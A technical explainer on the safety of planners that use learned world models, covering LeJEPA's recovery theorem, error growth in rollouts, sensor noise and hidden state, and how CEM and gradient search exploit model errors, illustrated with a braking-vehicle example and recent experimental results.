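Probes can show that a particular model has kept a particular quantity. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, joint-embedding training must recover all the variables that generate the images. The proof covers LeJEPA, the method SIGReg comes from. LeJEPA has no predictor and receives no actions. It trains an encoder to make the latent states of two related views, such as two frames of a video, as similar as possible, while SIGReg keeps the overall distribution of latent states Gaussian.

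Let $z$ now stand for the true variables in the first frame, for example the joint angles of a robot, and $z'$ for their values in the second. The theorem assumes that

- the variables are independent of one another, including in how they change;
- both frames come from the same overall distribution;
- each new value is a function of the old value of the same variable plus independent noise;
- the variables follow a Gaussian distribution, with $z' = \rho z + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\eta$, where $\eta$ is Gaussian noise and $\rho$, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between frames;
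- the latent state has as many dimensions as there are true variables.

The encoder maps the image of $z$ to a latent state $h(z)$. If the latent states are exactly Gaussian and the remaining loss is as low as possible, then $h(z) = Qz$, where $Q$ is a rotation or reflection. The latent state then contains every true variable, in rotated or reflected coordinates.

The proof compares linear and nonlinear relations between $z$ and $h(z)$. With $\rho = 0.9$, a latent feature that is linear in the variables has a correlation of 0.9 between the two frames, a purely quadratic feature has $0.9^2 = 0.81$, and a purely cubic one has $0.9^3 \approx 0.73$. Every nonlinear component therefore makes the two latent states less similar and raises the loss.

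Klindt and colleagues also prove a converse, that among worlds meeting the first three conditions, only those with Gaussian variables have this guarantee. Another theorem limits how far $h(z)$ can be from a rotation of $z$ when training comes close to the minimum without reaching it.

Few working environments meet these conditions exactly. For example, a vehicle's speed depends on its distance from the car in front, and a robot's joints have hard limits. Klindt and colleagues reply that task-relevant variables often combine many small influences, which tends to make them Gaussian, but they acknowledge that this is an argument rather than evidence.

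They also tested latent states with fewer dimensions than the eight true variables. The encoder recovered as many variables as it had room for and represented the rest poorly. It is not yet known what determines which variables it keeps. This is a concern for safety engineers because a safety constraint may depend on a variable that the encoder represents poorly.

### What the theorem means for planning

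If $h(z) = Qz$, a planner working in the latent space finds the same plan, at the same cost, as one working with the true variables, provided that the cost is unaffected by rotation and the planner has an accurate model of how actions change the latent state. The theorem assumes this model is given, but a real system must still learn it.

Rotating the latent space does not change the distance to a goal, provided that the same encoder processes the goal. A limit such as "the first joint stays below 90 degrees" cannot be applied directly in that space, because the rotation may have spread the joint's angle over several latent dimensions. Developers could measure the angle on some examples and fit a linear probe to recover it. The linear relation would make this easy, but the extra step adds its own error, and the planning theorem does not include constraints.

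Klindt and colleagues trained two encoders on images of a simulated arm with two joints to test the effect of data that doesn't fit the theorem's assumptions. For one encoder, the joint angles were drawn at random from the Gaussian distribution that the theorem assumes. The other was trained on pairs of frames from 10,000 recorded episodes of a policy moving the arm towards targets. They scored each encoder by $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect linear recovery and 0 for a result no better than always guessing the average.

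The joint angles explained the variation in the latent state with an $R^2$ of up to 0.95 when they were random, but at most 0.50 in the goal-directed recordings. Predicting the angles from the latent state with a linear probe worked better, with an $R^2$ of 0.80 and 0.78 for the two joints when the frames in a pair were eight steps apart. With consecutive frames, the values were 0.71 and −0.03, so the probe could not recover the second joint's angle.

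The difference also affected plans. For 30 pairs of start and goal positions, the researchers drew a straight line through each latent space and looked up the arm positions along it. The encoder trained on random angles gave paths about as short as possible, and the other encoder gave longer ones.

The recordings broke several assumptions at once. The angles were not Gaussian, the two joints changed at different rates, and angles wrapped around at the joint limits. The test can't isolate which of these caused the poor results. It does show that the same training method can work well or badly on data from one machine, depending on how the machine moved.

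Klindt and colleagues recommend collecting data with movements close to a random walk. That is easy in a simulator and reasonable for a small robot arm in a cage. A hospital cannot give patients random doses, and a car company cannot let its vehicles wander through traffic. Their existing records come from people pursuing goals and avoiding danger, and goal-directed data spoiled the recovery here.

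### How errors grow during a rollout

Even with a good latent state, each prediction has a small error, and a rollout feeds these errors back into the model. Let $F$ be the true transition from one latent state to the next and $f$ the learned model. Suppose that a single prediction from any true state along the plan is wrong by at most $\varepsilon$, and that predictions from two different states are at most $L$ times as far apart as the states themselves. If $L = 1.1$, the model can enlarge an existing error by up to 10% at each step.

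Call the error after $k$ steps $E_k$. The next error has two sources: the model starts from a slightly wrong state, and it makes a new mistake. So

$$E_{k+1} \le \underbrace{\|f(\hat s_k,a_k) - f(s_k,a_k)\|}_{\text{old error, enlarged}} + \underbrace{\|f(s_k,a_k) - F(s_k,a_k)\|}_{\text{new error}} \le L\,E_k + \varepsilon .$$

If the starting state is exact, the error is at most $\varepsilon$ after one step, $\varepsilon(1+L)$ after two and $\varepsilon(1+L+L^2)$ after three. Adding up the series for $H$ steps gives

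$$E_H \le \varepsilon\,\frac{L^H-1}{L-1} \quad (L \ne 1), \qquad E_H \le \varepsilon H \quad (L = 1).$$

With a one-step error of $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the bound takes these values:

| Sensitivity $L$ | 1 step | 10 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 1.0 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 1.1 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.57 | 11.6 |
| 1.2 | 0.01 | 0.26 | 1.87 | 455 |

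With $L = 1.1$, a model accurate to one centimetre per step could be wrong by up to 16 centimetres after 10 steps and 11.6 metres after 50. Over long horizons, the sensitivity $L$ matters more than one-step accuracy. Halving the one-step error $\varepsilon$ halves the bound, whereas reducing $L$ from 1.1 to 1.0 cuts it by a factor of 23 at 50 steps.

Sensitivity depends partly on the physics. With a damped door, the effect of a small difference in how hard someone pushed it soon fades, so $L$ is below 1. Contact between objects amplifies small differences, so a few millimetres can decide whether a gripper lifts a cup or tips it over.

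These figures are upper limits. Errors in different directions can cancel, and many rollouts stay far below the bound. But the bound requires $\varepsilon$ to limit the error at every state the plan passes through, and the average error on a test set doesn't guarantee this. Predictions can be much worse in unfamiliar conditions, and a search may favour plans whose outcomes the model predicts wrongly.

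Training can reduce how much the model's errors grow. LeWM makes each training prediction from the encoding of a real frame, so its prediction loss measures only the one-step error. MuZero's loss covers five steps of the model's own predictions, so it also penalises errors that build up over those steps. In Go, MuZero played as well with its learned model as a search that used the exact rules, even with 10 seconds per move instead of the 0.1 seconds typical of its training. In Atari games, more search improved the score only slightly, and the gain levelled off at about 100 simulations per move. Schrittwieser and colleagues think this may be because the model is less accurate there.

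### What replanning and short rollouts repair

An agent that replans starts each plan from a new observation, so the errors of its last rollout do not carry over into the next one. If it executes $K$ actions between observations, the part of the plan it follows has at most the error of a $K$-step rollout. But it still chooses those actions using predictions for the whole horizon, including the least accurate ones at the end.

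Replanning cannot repair the model error in the braking example from the introduction. The model predicts that full braking slows the vehicle at 5 m/s². Suppose worn brakes slow it at only 4 m/s². After one step of 0.1 seconds, the model is wrong by 0.1 m/s in speed and half a centimetre in position. After 20 steps, the position error is 2 metres, 400 times as large, because the speed error also grows at every step.

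The planner begins to brake 12 metres from the obstacle and predicts a stop with 2 metres to spare. With the worn brakes, the vehicle needs 12.5 metres to stop and hits the obstacle at 2 m/s. The planner had replanned in each of the eight rounds before braking, but driving at a constant speed gave it no information about the brakes. Observations reveal the error once braking starts, but the vehicle is already braking as hard as it can. Replanning helps only if an observation reveals the error while an action can still prevent the harm.

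Planning also takes time. LeWM completes a plan in just under a second, which is 48 times faster than DINO-WM. This vehicle travels 10 metres in one second.

Shorter rollouts keep the error down but leave out later events. The vehicle with a five-step horizon crashed although its model was perfect. The time the system takes to reach a safe state, about 20 steps for the vehicle, determines the necessary horizon, regardless of how far ahead the model can predict accurately. If the model is unreliable that many steps ahead, the designer can slow the vehicle down or widen its safety margin by at least the possible error.

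A designer can also keep rollouts short and add a final condition or a value estimate to cover what happens after the horizon. The final condition in the braking example, $\hat d \ge 2 + \hat v^2/10$, is based on the same deceleration of 5 m/s², so it fails with the same worn brakes. Dreamer uses imagined rollouts of 16 steps and a learned value estimate for later rewards. That estimate is learned largely from imagined rollouts, so it can inherit the model's errors.

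### Average accuracy and safe decisions

An average prediction error counts every prediction alike, but safety depends on the ones that change a decision. Wang and colleagues call an error decision-critical if it changes at least one safety-relevant relation among the candidate plans. Such relations include which plans meet the constraints, which are safest, which action the planner selects and how small the predicted safety margin gets. They write this as a test that compares a reference model $M$ with another model $M'$:

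$$\mathrm{DCE}(M, M') = \mathbf 1\big[\,G(M, s_t, \mathcal A_t) \ne G(M', s_t, \mathcal A_t)\,\big].$$

$\mathcal A_t$ is the set of candidate plans, and $G$ is the list of relations for the latent state $s_t$. The result is 1 if the two lists differ and 0 otherwise.

A model with a smaller average error can lead the planner to a more dangerous choice. The three braking plans that met the constraint had predicted gaps of 10, 5 and 2 metres. If one model overestimates the first gap by 3 metres and predicts the other two correctly, its average error is 1 metre, but the same plans remain acceptable and the planner makes the same choice. If another model uses a braking deceleration of 5 m/s² when the true value is 4.9, its error is only 0.2 metres for each plan, but the planner selects a plan that actually ends 1.8 metres from the obstacle and breaks the 2-metre limit.

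If $G$ contains the exact safety margin, almost any difference between two models sets the indicator to 1, including the harmless error of 3 metres, so testers must set a tolerance. They also need a reference they can trust, which is available in a simulator but rarely in a hospital or on a road. Wang and colleagues say that the indicator is not a universal safety metric and that testers must report it with the planner, the horizon and the real outcome.

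Experiments confirm that prediction error is only weakly linked to planning success. In the *stable-worldmodel* paper, Maes and colleagues ran 256 Push-T trajectories in each of four settings. The first used expert recordings from the training data, the second used held-out expert recordings, the third used recordings of random actions, and the fourth added changes in colour, shape, size and background. For each trajectory, they computed LeWM's average squared prediction error and noted whether the plan succeeded.

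Prediction errors were higher in the less familiar settings. Within each setting, though, successful and failed plans had largely the same range of errors, so prediction error alone was not a reliable guide to whether a plan would work. PLDM showed the same pattern. Maes and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar inputs, rather than the size of the prediction error, are the main cause of failure. The overlap doesn't establish that cause, and it has a simpler partial explanation. A planner only compares plans, so an error that shifts all their scores equally doesn't affect its choice, but even a small error can make it choose a plan that fails if it reverses the order of two plans.

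The experiment measured success at pushing a block, so it doesn't show how prediction error relates to collisions. The safety argument depends on the share of dangerous actions that the model wrongly passes, $m$ in the formula from the case for planners. Ordinary recordings contain few dangerous actions, so they give a poor estimate of $m$. To measure it, developers have to carry out dangerous plans where nobody can get hurt, in a simulator or with dummies, and count how many the model had passed.

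## Sensor noise and hidden state

The error bound for rollouts assumed that the first state was exact. A real planner starts from an estimate based on imperfect sensor readings, and every rollout inherits the error in that estimate. If the estimate is wrong by $E_0$, the bound becomes

$$E_H \le L^H E_0 + \varepsilon\,\frac{L^H-1}{L-1} .$$

With a sensitivity of $L = 1.1$, a starting error of 10 cm can grow to 26 cm after 10 steps and almost 12 m after 50, even if the world model makes no errors. In the braking example, suppose the vehicle drives at 10.5 m/s but its speed sensor reads 10 m/s. It needs 11 m to stop instead of the predicted 10 m, which uses half of the 2 m safety margin.

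### Five kinds of sensor error

| Error | In the braking example | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Readings scatter around the true gap | Combining several readings |
| Bias | Every reading is 1 m too long | Calibration, or a second type of sensor |
| Delay | A reading is 0.2 s old, so it shows a gap 2 m too long | Time stamps, and predicting forward to the present |
| Dropout | No reading arrives for 0.5 s, while the vehicle travels 5 m | Predicting until the next reading, with growing uncertainty |
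| Occlusion | A parked van hides a pedestrian | Slowing down, or moving to get a better view |

Averaging four independent readings halves the random noise but doesn't reduce bias. Dropout is manageable if the software marks the reading as missing. If the software repeats the last image instead, the planner receives an old gap measurement labelled as current, which is in effect an unreported delay. Under occlusion, even a camera that works perfectly can provide no information about the pedestrian, so a sharper camera in the same place wouldn't help.

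### Predict, compare, correct

A filter reduces random noise by combining each new reading with a prediction. The standard method is the Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kalman published in 1960. In every round, the filter

1. predicts the current gap from its last estimate and the vehicle's motion;
2. compares this prediction with the new reading;
3. corrects the prediction by a fraction of the difference, called the gain.

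Suppose the filter predicts a gap of 12 m with a standard deviation of 1.0 m, and the sensor reads 12.5 m with a standard deviation of 0.5 m. If the two errors are independent, the best gain is

$$K = \frac{1.0^2}{1.0^2 + 0.5^2} = 0.8 .$$

The new estimate is $12 + 0.8 \times 0.5 = 12.4$ m. Its standard deviation is $\sqrt{1-0.8} \times 1.0 = 0.45$ m, slightly lower than the sensor's alone.

The 0.45 m uncertainty depends only on the assumed standard deviations, not on the sensor's readings. If the sensor has an unknown bias of 1 m, the first reading shifts the estimate by 0.8 m and later readings bring the shift close to 1 m, but the filter still reports an uncertainty of 0.45 m.

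Dreamer's world model has learned a similar procedure: it predicts each code from its memory before the image arrives. LeWM and DINO-WM have much shorter memories. *Does Latent Planning Survive Point Clouds?* (Oberweger, Schwingshackl and Murschitz, 2026) ran both with a window of three frames. An object that stays hidden for longer than the window is absent from the planner's input. Both encoders also output a single latent state without a standard deviation, so the planner cannot widen its margin when the estimate is poor.

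### How much margin the uncertainty requires

With an uncertain gap $d$, the planner cannot guarantee the 2 m limit, but it can limit the risk of breaking it. A chance constraint requires $\Pr(d < 2) \le \delta$, where $\delta$ is the accepted risk. If the estimation error is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, the planner can meet this by requiring

$$\hat d \ge 2 + z_\delta\,\sigma ,$$

where $z_\delta$ is 3.09 for a risk of one in a thousand and 4.75 for one in a million. With $\sigma = 0.45$ m, the extra margins are 1.4 m and 2.1 m. The vehicle then starts braking after 0.6 or 0.5 seconds instead of 0.8. These margins cover only the error in the current gap, so uncertainty about the brakes would need more distance.

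A thousandfold reduction in risk for an extra 0.7 m looks like a bargain, but it depends on the assumed bell curve. If the designer knows only the standard deviation and must allow for any distribution of errors, Cantelli's inequality gives the required margins:

| Accepted risk | Margin with Gaussian errors | Margin for any distribution |
|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 1.4 m | 14 m |
| One in a million | 2.1 m | 447 m |

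Real sensors are not as bad as the worst case in the last column, but their large errors often have different causes from their small ones. A radar signal may bounce off a metal barrier, or a vision system may mistake a shadow for open road. Suppose a reflection makes the readings 5 m too long in one stop out of 10,000. The first of these readings shifts the estimate by 4 m, which is more than either Gaussian margin, so the risk rises to about 1 in 10,000, 100 times the stated figure. A thousand test stops would give a good estimate of the standard deviation but would most likely include no reflection.

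Filters often guard against such errors by rejecting readings that are too far from the prediction. In the example, the difference between reading and prediction has a standard deviation of 1.12 m, so a limit of four standard deviations would reject the reflection. But a pedestrian who steps in front of the vehicle also changes the measured gap abruptly, so the same rule could reject that reading.

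### Hidden states and beliefs

When part of the state is hidden, an agent faces what researchers call a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). The agent doesn't know the true state $x$, so it keeps a belief $b(x)$, which gives the probability of each possible state. After an action $a_t$ and a new observation $o_{t+1}$, the belief becomes

$$b_{t+1}(x') \;\propto\; p(o_{t+1} \mid x') \sum_x p(x' \mid x, a_t)\, b_t(x) .$$

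The sum predicts which states are possible now, and the factor in front of it raises the probability of those that fit the observation. The Kalman filter is the special case with linear dynamics and Gaussian errors.

Planning on the single most likely state ignores the rest of the belief. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a child is about to run out from behind a parked van. The most likely state contains no child, so a planner that uses only this state keeps its speed. If the penalty is 2 for slowing down and 10,000 for a collision, keeping speed has an expected penalty of 200, so a planner that uses the whole belief slows down.

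Such a planner may do better still by first moving sideways to see past the van. If this move has a cost of 1 and reveals whether a child is there, the average cost falls to 1.04, because the vehicle slows down only when there is a child. A planner that treats the most likely state as certain never makes this move, because in its model the move adds cost and provides no new information.

Averaging the possible states can be misleading. If a cyclist is equally likely to pass on the left or the right, the average position is straight ahead, where the cyclist will not be. A network trained on squared error, like LeWM's predictor, tends to predict such averages. Oberweger and colleagues prove that when a goal leaves part of the scene unspecified, a network trained this way outputs the average of the matching latent states. This average may not correspond to any real scene.

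Planning over beliefs takes far more computation than planning from a single estimated state. With 10 actions and 10 possible observations per step, a search five steps deep has ten billion branches. Designers therefore often draw sample states from the belief and check each plan against all of them. If the belief gives a 2% probability that a child is behind a parked van, 100 samples will all miss the child 13% of the time. They will miss a one-in-a-thousand hazard 90% of the time. For severe hazards, it is safer to assume that any hidden area may be occupied.

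*Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) uses a block-pouring task to show that hidden state matters even when the physics contains no randomness. The researchers fixed the physical parameters and trained a world model on about 3,000 trajectories. Small differences in a block's angle were hard to see in the images but could change the outcome of an action. Choosing actions that allow for disturbances in the latent state improved safety in this setting too.

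### An optimal estimator with an optimal controller

Combining an optimal estimator with an optimal controller can produce a fragile system. John Doyle's 1978 paper *Guaranteed Margins for LQG Regulators* proved that regulators built this way have no guaranteed stability margins.

In a linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) problem, the dynamics are linear, the cost is quadratic and the noise is Gaussian. The lowest expected cost comes from combining a Kalman filter, which estimates the state, with the controller that would be optimal if the state were known. When the state is known, that controller keeps the system stable as long as the motor has more than half the strength the model assumes, with no upper limit. Doyle gave an example with two state variables in which the controller uses the filter's estimates instead. With both of the example's free parameters set to 60, the system becomes unstable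 if the motor is more than about 1% stronger or about 7% weaker than assumed. Larger parameters bring both tolerances closer to zero.

Many linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) systems tolerate large modeling errors, but Doyle proved that optimality alone doesn't guarantee this. The same caution applies to a learned encoder combined with a planner, which has less theory behind it. Even if each part tests well separately, the complete loop still needs to be tested under changes such as weaker brakes or a delayed camera.

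### Does latent prediction remove noise?

LeCun wants latent prediction to leave out unpredictable detail such as moving leaves. Sensor noise differs from such detail because it is an error in the reading rather than a real change in the scene, and a model that handles one may not handle the other.

World models are especially likely to miss rare hazards in training. Suppose a hazard appears in one of 10,000 training frames and the model's error in that frame is 100 times the usual error. The hazard still accounts for only about 1% of the total loss, so the model can achieve a low loss without representing it.

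A world model's latent state can lose details that nobody chose to discard. Oberweger and colleagues trained two JEPA models with the same architecture on point clouds from 1,999 depth-camera recordings of real robot arms. The models differed only in how they prevented collapse. Point-LeWM used SIGReg, while Point-Delta-JEPA had to reconstruct the robot's actions from changes in the latent state. A probe could read the gripper's opening width from Point-Delta-JEPA to within 1.1 cm, but could hardly recover it from Point-LeWM. A limit on that width would therefore be practical with Point-Delta-JEPA but not with Point-LeWM.

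The same researchers also tested models on small objects in simulated laser scans. In the Push-T scans, only about 0.5% of the points fall on the pusher and the block, and 98% fall on the ground. With clean scans, Point-LeWM succeeded in 84% of attempts and Point-Delta-JEPA in 71%, so small size alone did not make the models miss the objects. But when the researchers added random errors to the measured distances, with a standard deviation of 0.25% or 0.5% of the scan's diagonal, both success rates fell below 5%. In the cube task, where moving objects account for about 15% of the points, this noise had almost no effect.

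An object's share of the points only partly explains how noise affects performance. In the two-room task, the moving agent accounts for only 0.3% of the points, yet Point-LeWM kept 80% of its normal success rate under the weaker noise. Oberweger and colleagues attribute the Push-T failure to the pusher and block being so thin that the noise overwhelms them. Noise could obscure a cable on a factory floor in the same way.

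Missing points did less damage than wrong ones. With half the points removed, Point-LeWM kept 99% of its success in the two-room task and 95% in a task with a two-jointed arm. Both models had trained on clean scans, and training on noisy ones might make them more robust. Even so, these results contradict the idea that latent prediction alone removes sensor noise.

### Tests with degraded images

In *Beyond Task Success*, Lee and Zhang (2026) traced sensor errors through the DINO-WM planner. They ran it on the same 50 simulated drawer tasks with clean images and with ten kinds of degraded ones. For each kind, they measured how much of the initial difference in the latent state remained after a rollout. They also checked where the best of 300 candidate plans under clean images ranked under degraded ones.

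| Images | Difference left after the rollout | Median rank of the best clean plan | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | – | 1 | 60% |
| Low light | 5% | 1 | 52% |
| Overexposed | 8% | 1 | 50% |
| 5 steps late | 33% | 32 | 66% |
| 10 steps late | 71% | 89.5 | 66% |

The rollouts removed most of the effect of bad lighting but much less of the effect of delay. The success rates don't follow this pattern, and with 50 tasks, none of the ten differences from clean images is statistically clear. Delay was probably harmless here because a drawer stays where it is until the robot moves it. For a vehicle moving at 10 m/s, a position estimated from a one-second-old image is off by 10 m.

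The planner was most sensitive to errors in the latest frame. When the latest of three frames was replaced with the one before it, the plan that ranked first on clean input fell to a median rank of 19. Replacing the middle frame left its median rank at 1. Both changes shifted the latent state by almost the same amount, so the size of the shift is a poor predictor of its effect on the plan.

Dangerous cases also did not show up in the average errors. On tasks that the planner solved with clean images, the final position error rose in 85 of 150 trials with visual degradation and in 79 of 150 with delayed or missing frames. It rose by 40 mm or more in 32 of the trials with visual degradation, but in only 3 of those with delayed or missing frames.

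Lee and Zhang also compared DINO-WM with LeWM on a cube task, using only cases that each model could solve with clean images. In low light, DINO-WM solved 8 of 17 cases and LeWM solved 2 of 15. After the rollout, 85% of the difference caused by low light remained in LeWM, compared with 23% in DINO-WM. Both models predict in latent space, so latent prediction alone doesn't make a planner robust to poor lighting.

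To test occlusion and distraction, Maes and colleagues placed solid squares at random positions in the Push-T images. The planners tolerated a few squares, but success fell rapidly as more were added. The researchers call this a "quadratic decay" and found it with all the world models they tested. If the loss of success is quadratic, doubling the number of squares quadruples the loss, so a test with one or two squares would make the planners look more robust than they are. A square can hide the block or merely add an unfamiliar shape, and the test doesn't separate these effects.

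Planners can work well despite unbiased random noise. *Sparse Imagination for Efficient Visual World Model Planning* (2025) reports that planning still worked when the researchers added such noise to the world model's inputs. In *Learning Causal Structure Distributions for Robust Planning* (2025), a model that learns which variables influence one another outperformed its baseline at six levels of noise in a simulated robot's state estimate. The researchers suggest that it did better because it has fewer connections through which noise can spread.

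### Rejecting surprising readings

A world model can also help detect faulty sensors. In *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues (2025) measured surprise in Dreamer as the KL divergence between the code it predicts for the next observation and the code it computes from the actual one. When surprise is unusually high, their method switches off sensors to find the combination that gives the least surprise. They randomly hid sensors during training to prepare the model for this.

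In a driving simulator, researchers disturbed up to five sensors with noise, glare, delays and other faults, always leaving at least one working and never telling the agent which had failed. Their agent kept earning high rewards as more sensors failed, while the other methods' rewards fell further. With a single sensor, the method can reject the image and continue from the model's own prediction, but errors then build up as in any rollout.

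This approach favours sensors that agree with the prediction, but a working camera will disagree with it when a pedestrian appears unexpectedly. A camera frozen on an image of an empty road may match the prediction better. Oberweger and colleagues found a similar pattern in their models, where prediction error rose sharply when an object on a table moved suddenly or vanished, but hardly changed when half of the points in a scan were missing. Rejecting the readings with the largest prediction error would then discard the real event and keep the degraded scan.

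When surprise is high, slowing down is therefore a better response than ignoring a sensor. It gives the vehicle time to take more readings, and it is the right response whether the camera has failed or a pedestrian has stepped into the road.

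## How search chooses actions and exploits model errors

With a world model and a state estimate, a planner can predict the outcome of any action sequence, but it can't try them all. The braking vehicle, with two possible actions at each of 30 steps, has about a billion sequences, and a robot arm, whose actions are continuous, has infinitely many. Planners therefore try a few hundred or a few thousand sequences and use their scores to decide which to try next. This search can settle on a plan because the model predicts a better outcome than the plan would actually produce, which researchers call model exploitation.

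### Three ways to search

PlaNet, DINO-WM, LeWM and V-JEPA 2-AC all use the cross-entropy method (CEM), which works in rounds:

1. The planner starts with a wide Gaussian distribution over action sequences.
2. It draws $N$ sequences from this distribution.
3. The world model rolls out each sequence, and the objective scores the predicted outcome.
4. The planner keeps the $K$ sequences with the lowest predicted cost.
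5. It refits the distribution, using the mean and the spread of those $K$ sequences.
6. It goes back to step 2. After the last round, the mean of the distribution is the plan.

Suppose a robot should push a block 3 cm to the right, and a plan is a single number, the length of the push. The planner draws five pushes from a distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 2 cm: −2.1, −0.4, 0.9, 1.8 and 3.2. It keeps the two with the best predicted results, 1.8 and 3.2, and uses their mean (2.5) and standard deviation (0.7) for the next round's distribution. Tian, Wen and Li (2026) ran this procedure, the cross-entropy method (CEM), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* They sampled 300 sequences in each of 30 rounds and kept the best 30 each time, which takes 9,000 rollouts per plan.

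Model predictive path integral control (MPPI) also samples and refits, but it gives more weight to sequences with lower predicted cost. A sequence with predicted cost $\hat c_i$ gets a weight proportional to $\exp(-\hat c_i/T)$, where the designer sets the temperature $T$. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (Younger, 2026) used $T = 0.5$, so a sequence with a predicted cost one unit lower gets 7.4 times the weight. At a low temperature, a single sequence whose cost the model underestimates can dominate the weighted average.

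Gradient-based planning starts from one sequence and improves it. Because a neural network is differentiable, the planner can calculate how the predicted cost would change if it changed each action slightly. It then moves all the actions a small step in the direction that lowers the cost,

$$a \leftarrow a - \alpha\,\nabla_a \hat c(a),$$

rolls out the new sequence and repeats. Each step needs one rollout instead of hundreds. Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, needed between seconds and a couple of minutes per plan on the Push-T task this way, compared with a few minutes to over half an hour for CEM. The drawback is that small steps can lead into a dead end, a plan that no small change improves although much better plans exist elsewhere.

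### Why the best-looking plan is overrated

Suppose that a planner compares 1,000 plans that are in fact equally good. The model scores each with an independent, normally distributed error of standard deviation $s$ and mean zero. The planner picks the plan with the best score, which is the one with the most favourable error. That plan looks better than it is by an average of

$$s\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,N\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{N-1}\,dx \;\approx\; 3.2\,s \qquad (N = 1{,}000),$$

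where $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and the cumulative distribution of the standard normal. The figure is $1.5\,s$ for 10 plans, $2.5\,s$ for 100 and $3.9\,s$ for 10,000. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, give the approximation $s\sqrt{2\ln N}$, which is slightly too high at $3.7\,s$ for 1,000 plans. The effect is known as the optimizer's curse.

Only errors that differ between plans count towards $s$. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (2026) rolls out alternative actions from the same starting state to separate these errors from those shared by all plans.

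If all the plans are equally good, choosing an overrated one does no harm, although it misleads an overseer who reads the predicted outcome. Now let the true costs vary too, with standard deviation $q$ and independently of the errors. On average, the real share of a predicted advantage is then

$$\frac{q^2}{q^2+s^2} .$$

The share due to real differences between plans is 80% if the plans' true costs vary twice as much as the model's errors, and 20% if they vary half as much. CEM makes its candidates more similar in every round, so their true costs also become more similar, but the errors may not shrink as much. Tian and colleagues measured this share for DINO-WM on the Wall task, where an agent must pass through a door into another room. It fell from 85% in round 10 to 44% in round 20, so by round 20 the search was selecting mostly on model error.

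Under these assumptions, further search wastes computation but doesn't make the chosen plan worse on average. If the model's largest errors favour bad plans, however, further search does make the chosen plan worse. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 is a dangerous plan that the model rates above every good one. A planner that chose a candidate at random would pick a dangerous plan 0.1% of the time, but one that chooses the highest-scoring candidate picks a dangerous plan whenever its search includes one. The chance of that is 10% with 100 independent candidates, 63% with 1,000 and 99.99% with 9,000.

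### How often planners end in adversarial plans

An adversarial example is an input optimised to make a neural network give the wrong answer, such as a pattern of coloured blocks that a classifier labels a cat. Tian and colleagues call a plan adversarial if the model predicts that it will reach the goal but it fails when executed. They ran each planner once per problem, without replanning, and executed its current plan in the simulator after every round. The adversarial rate is the percentage of problems the planner failed with its final plan, among those it had solved in at least one round.

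| World model | Task | CEM | MPPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | Wall | 52% (64 of 122) | 68% (75 of 111) |
| JEPA-WM | Wall | 14% (15 of 104) | 32% (35 of 110) |
| LeWM | Reacher (two-jointed arm) | 47% (64 of 137) | – |
| LeWM | Cube | 16% (25 of 152) | 17% (25 of 151) |
| LeWM | Push-T | 8% (15 of 178) | – |
| LeWM | TwoRoom | 7% (12 of 165) | 7% (13 of 185) |
| JEPA-WM | Push-T | 6% (3 of 48) | – |
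| DINO-WM | Push-T | 0% (0 of 46) | – |
| DINO-WM | PointMaze | 0% (0 of 50) | – |

The rates depend more on the combination of model and task than on the planner. DINO-WM has both the highest and lowest rates. On the Wall task, the success rate of its CEM plans peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60. The predicted cost fell throughout, while the true cost rose after round 11.

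Tian and colleagues traced the high adversarial rate on Wall to a mistake in the training data. In the images, the agent moves two units per unit of action, but the stored positions record only one. The model learned both, so it underestimated how far an action would change the position, and the search selected actions that were too large. Fine-tuning on corrected positions reduced the adversarial rate from 52% to 5% and raised success to 82%. The original rate is therefore partly specific to this dataset. But the faulty model had a normal validation loss, so the usual check on a trained model did not detect the error.

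The model's predicted cost didn't reliably distinguish failing plans from successful ones either. It did about as well as chance, and the best of several novelty scores did little better. Replanning can also hide the problem. The standard Wall benchmark stops each search after 10 rounds and lets the agent plan again, and CEM then succeeds in 88% of cases. But a vehicle that misjudges its braking distance may not get a chance to replan.

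### When more search helps

A planner can also fail because it never tried a good plan. Jia and colleagues tested for this by scoring a known solution with the planner's own predicted cost. If the known solution has a lower predicted cost than every plan the search tried, they classify the case as a search failure. Otherwise, they classify it as a scoring failure.

On Push-T, search failures accounted for 29 of DINO-WM's 34 failures and 23 of JEPA-WM's 28. On Metaworld, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, the known solution never scored better than the search's candidates. The objective there separated successes from failures well when applied to real outcomes (0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), but barely better than chance when applied to predicted outcomes (0.54). A search four times as large lowered the true cost only in the settings where search failures dominated, and the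 reduction was clear only for DINO-WM.

On Wall, Jia and colleagues count 19 of 25 failures as search failures. This is compatible with the adversarial rates because the two tests measure different things, and the same problem can be positive on both. This happens when CEM abandons a working plan for a failing one with a lower predicted cost, while the known solution has a lower predicted cost than either. Jia and colleagues also say that their label doesn't guarantee that a larger search would find the solution. The search could find another overrated plan first.

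### Optimisers that use gradients

Gradients could make exploitation worse, since they lead directly to whatever lowers the predicted cost. Using DINO-WM on PointMaze, Agrawal and colleagues compared a plan's predicted distance to the goal with its true distance in the simulator. With gradient-based planning, the predicted distance fell while the true distance hardly improved. With CEM there was practically no gap between the two, and they concluded that sampling appears more robust to model error. PointMaze is also one of the two tasks where Tian and colleagues found no adversarial plans with DINO-WM and CEM, but the same model's 52% on Wall shows that the conclusion doesn't hold for every task.

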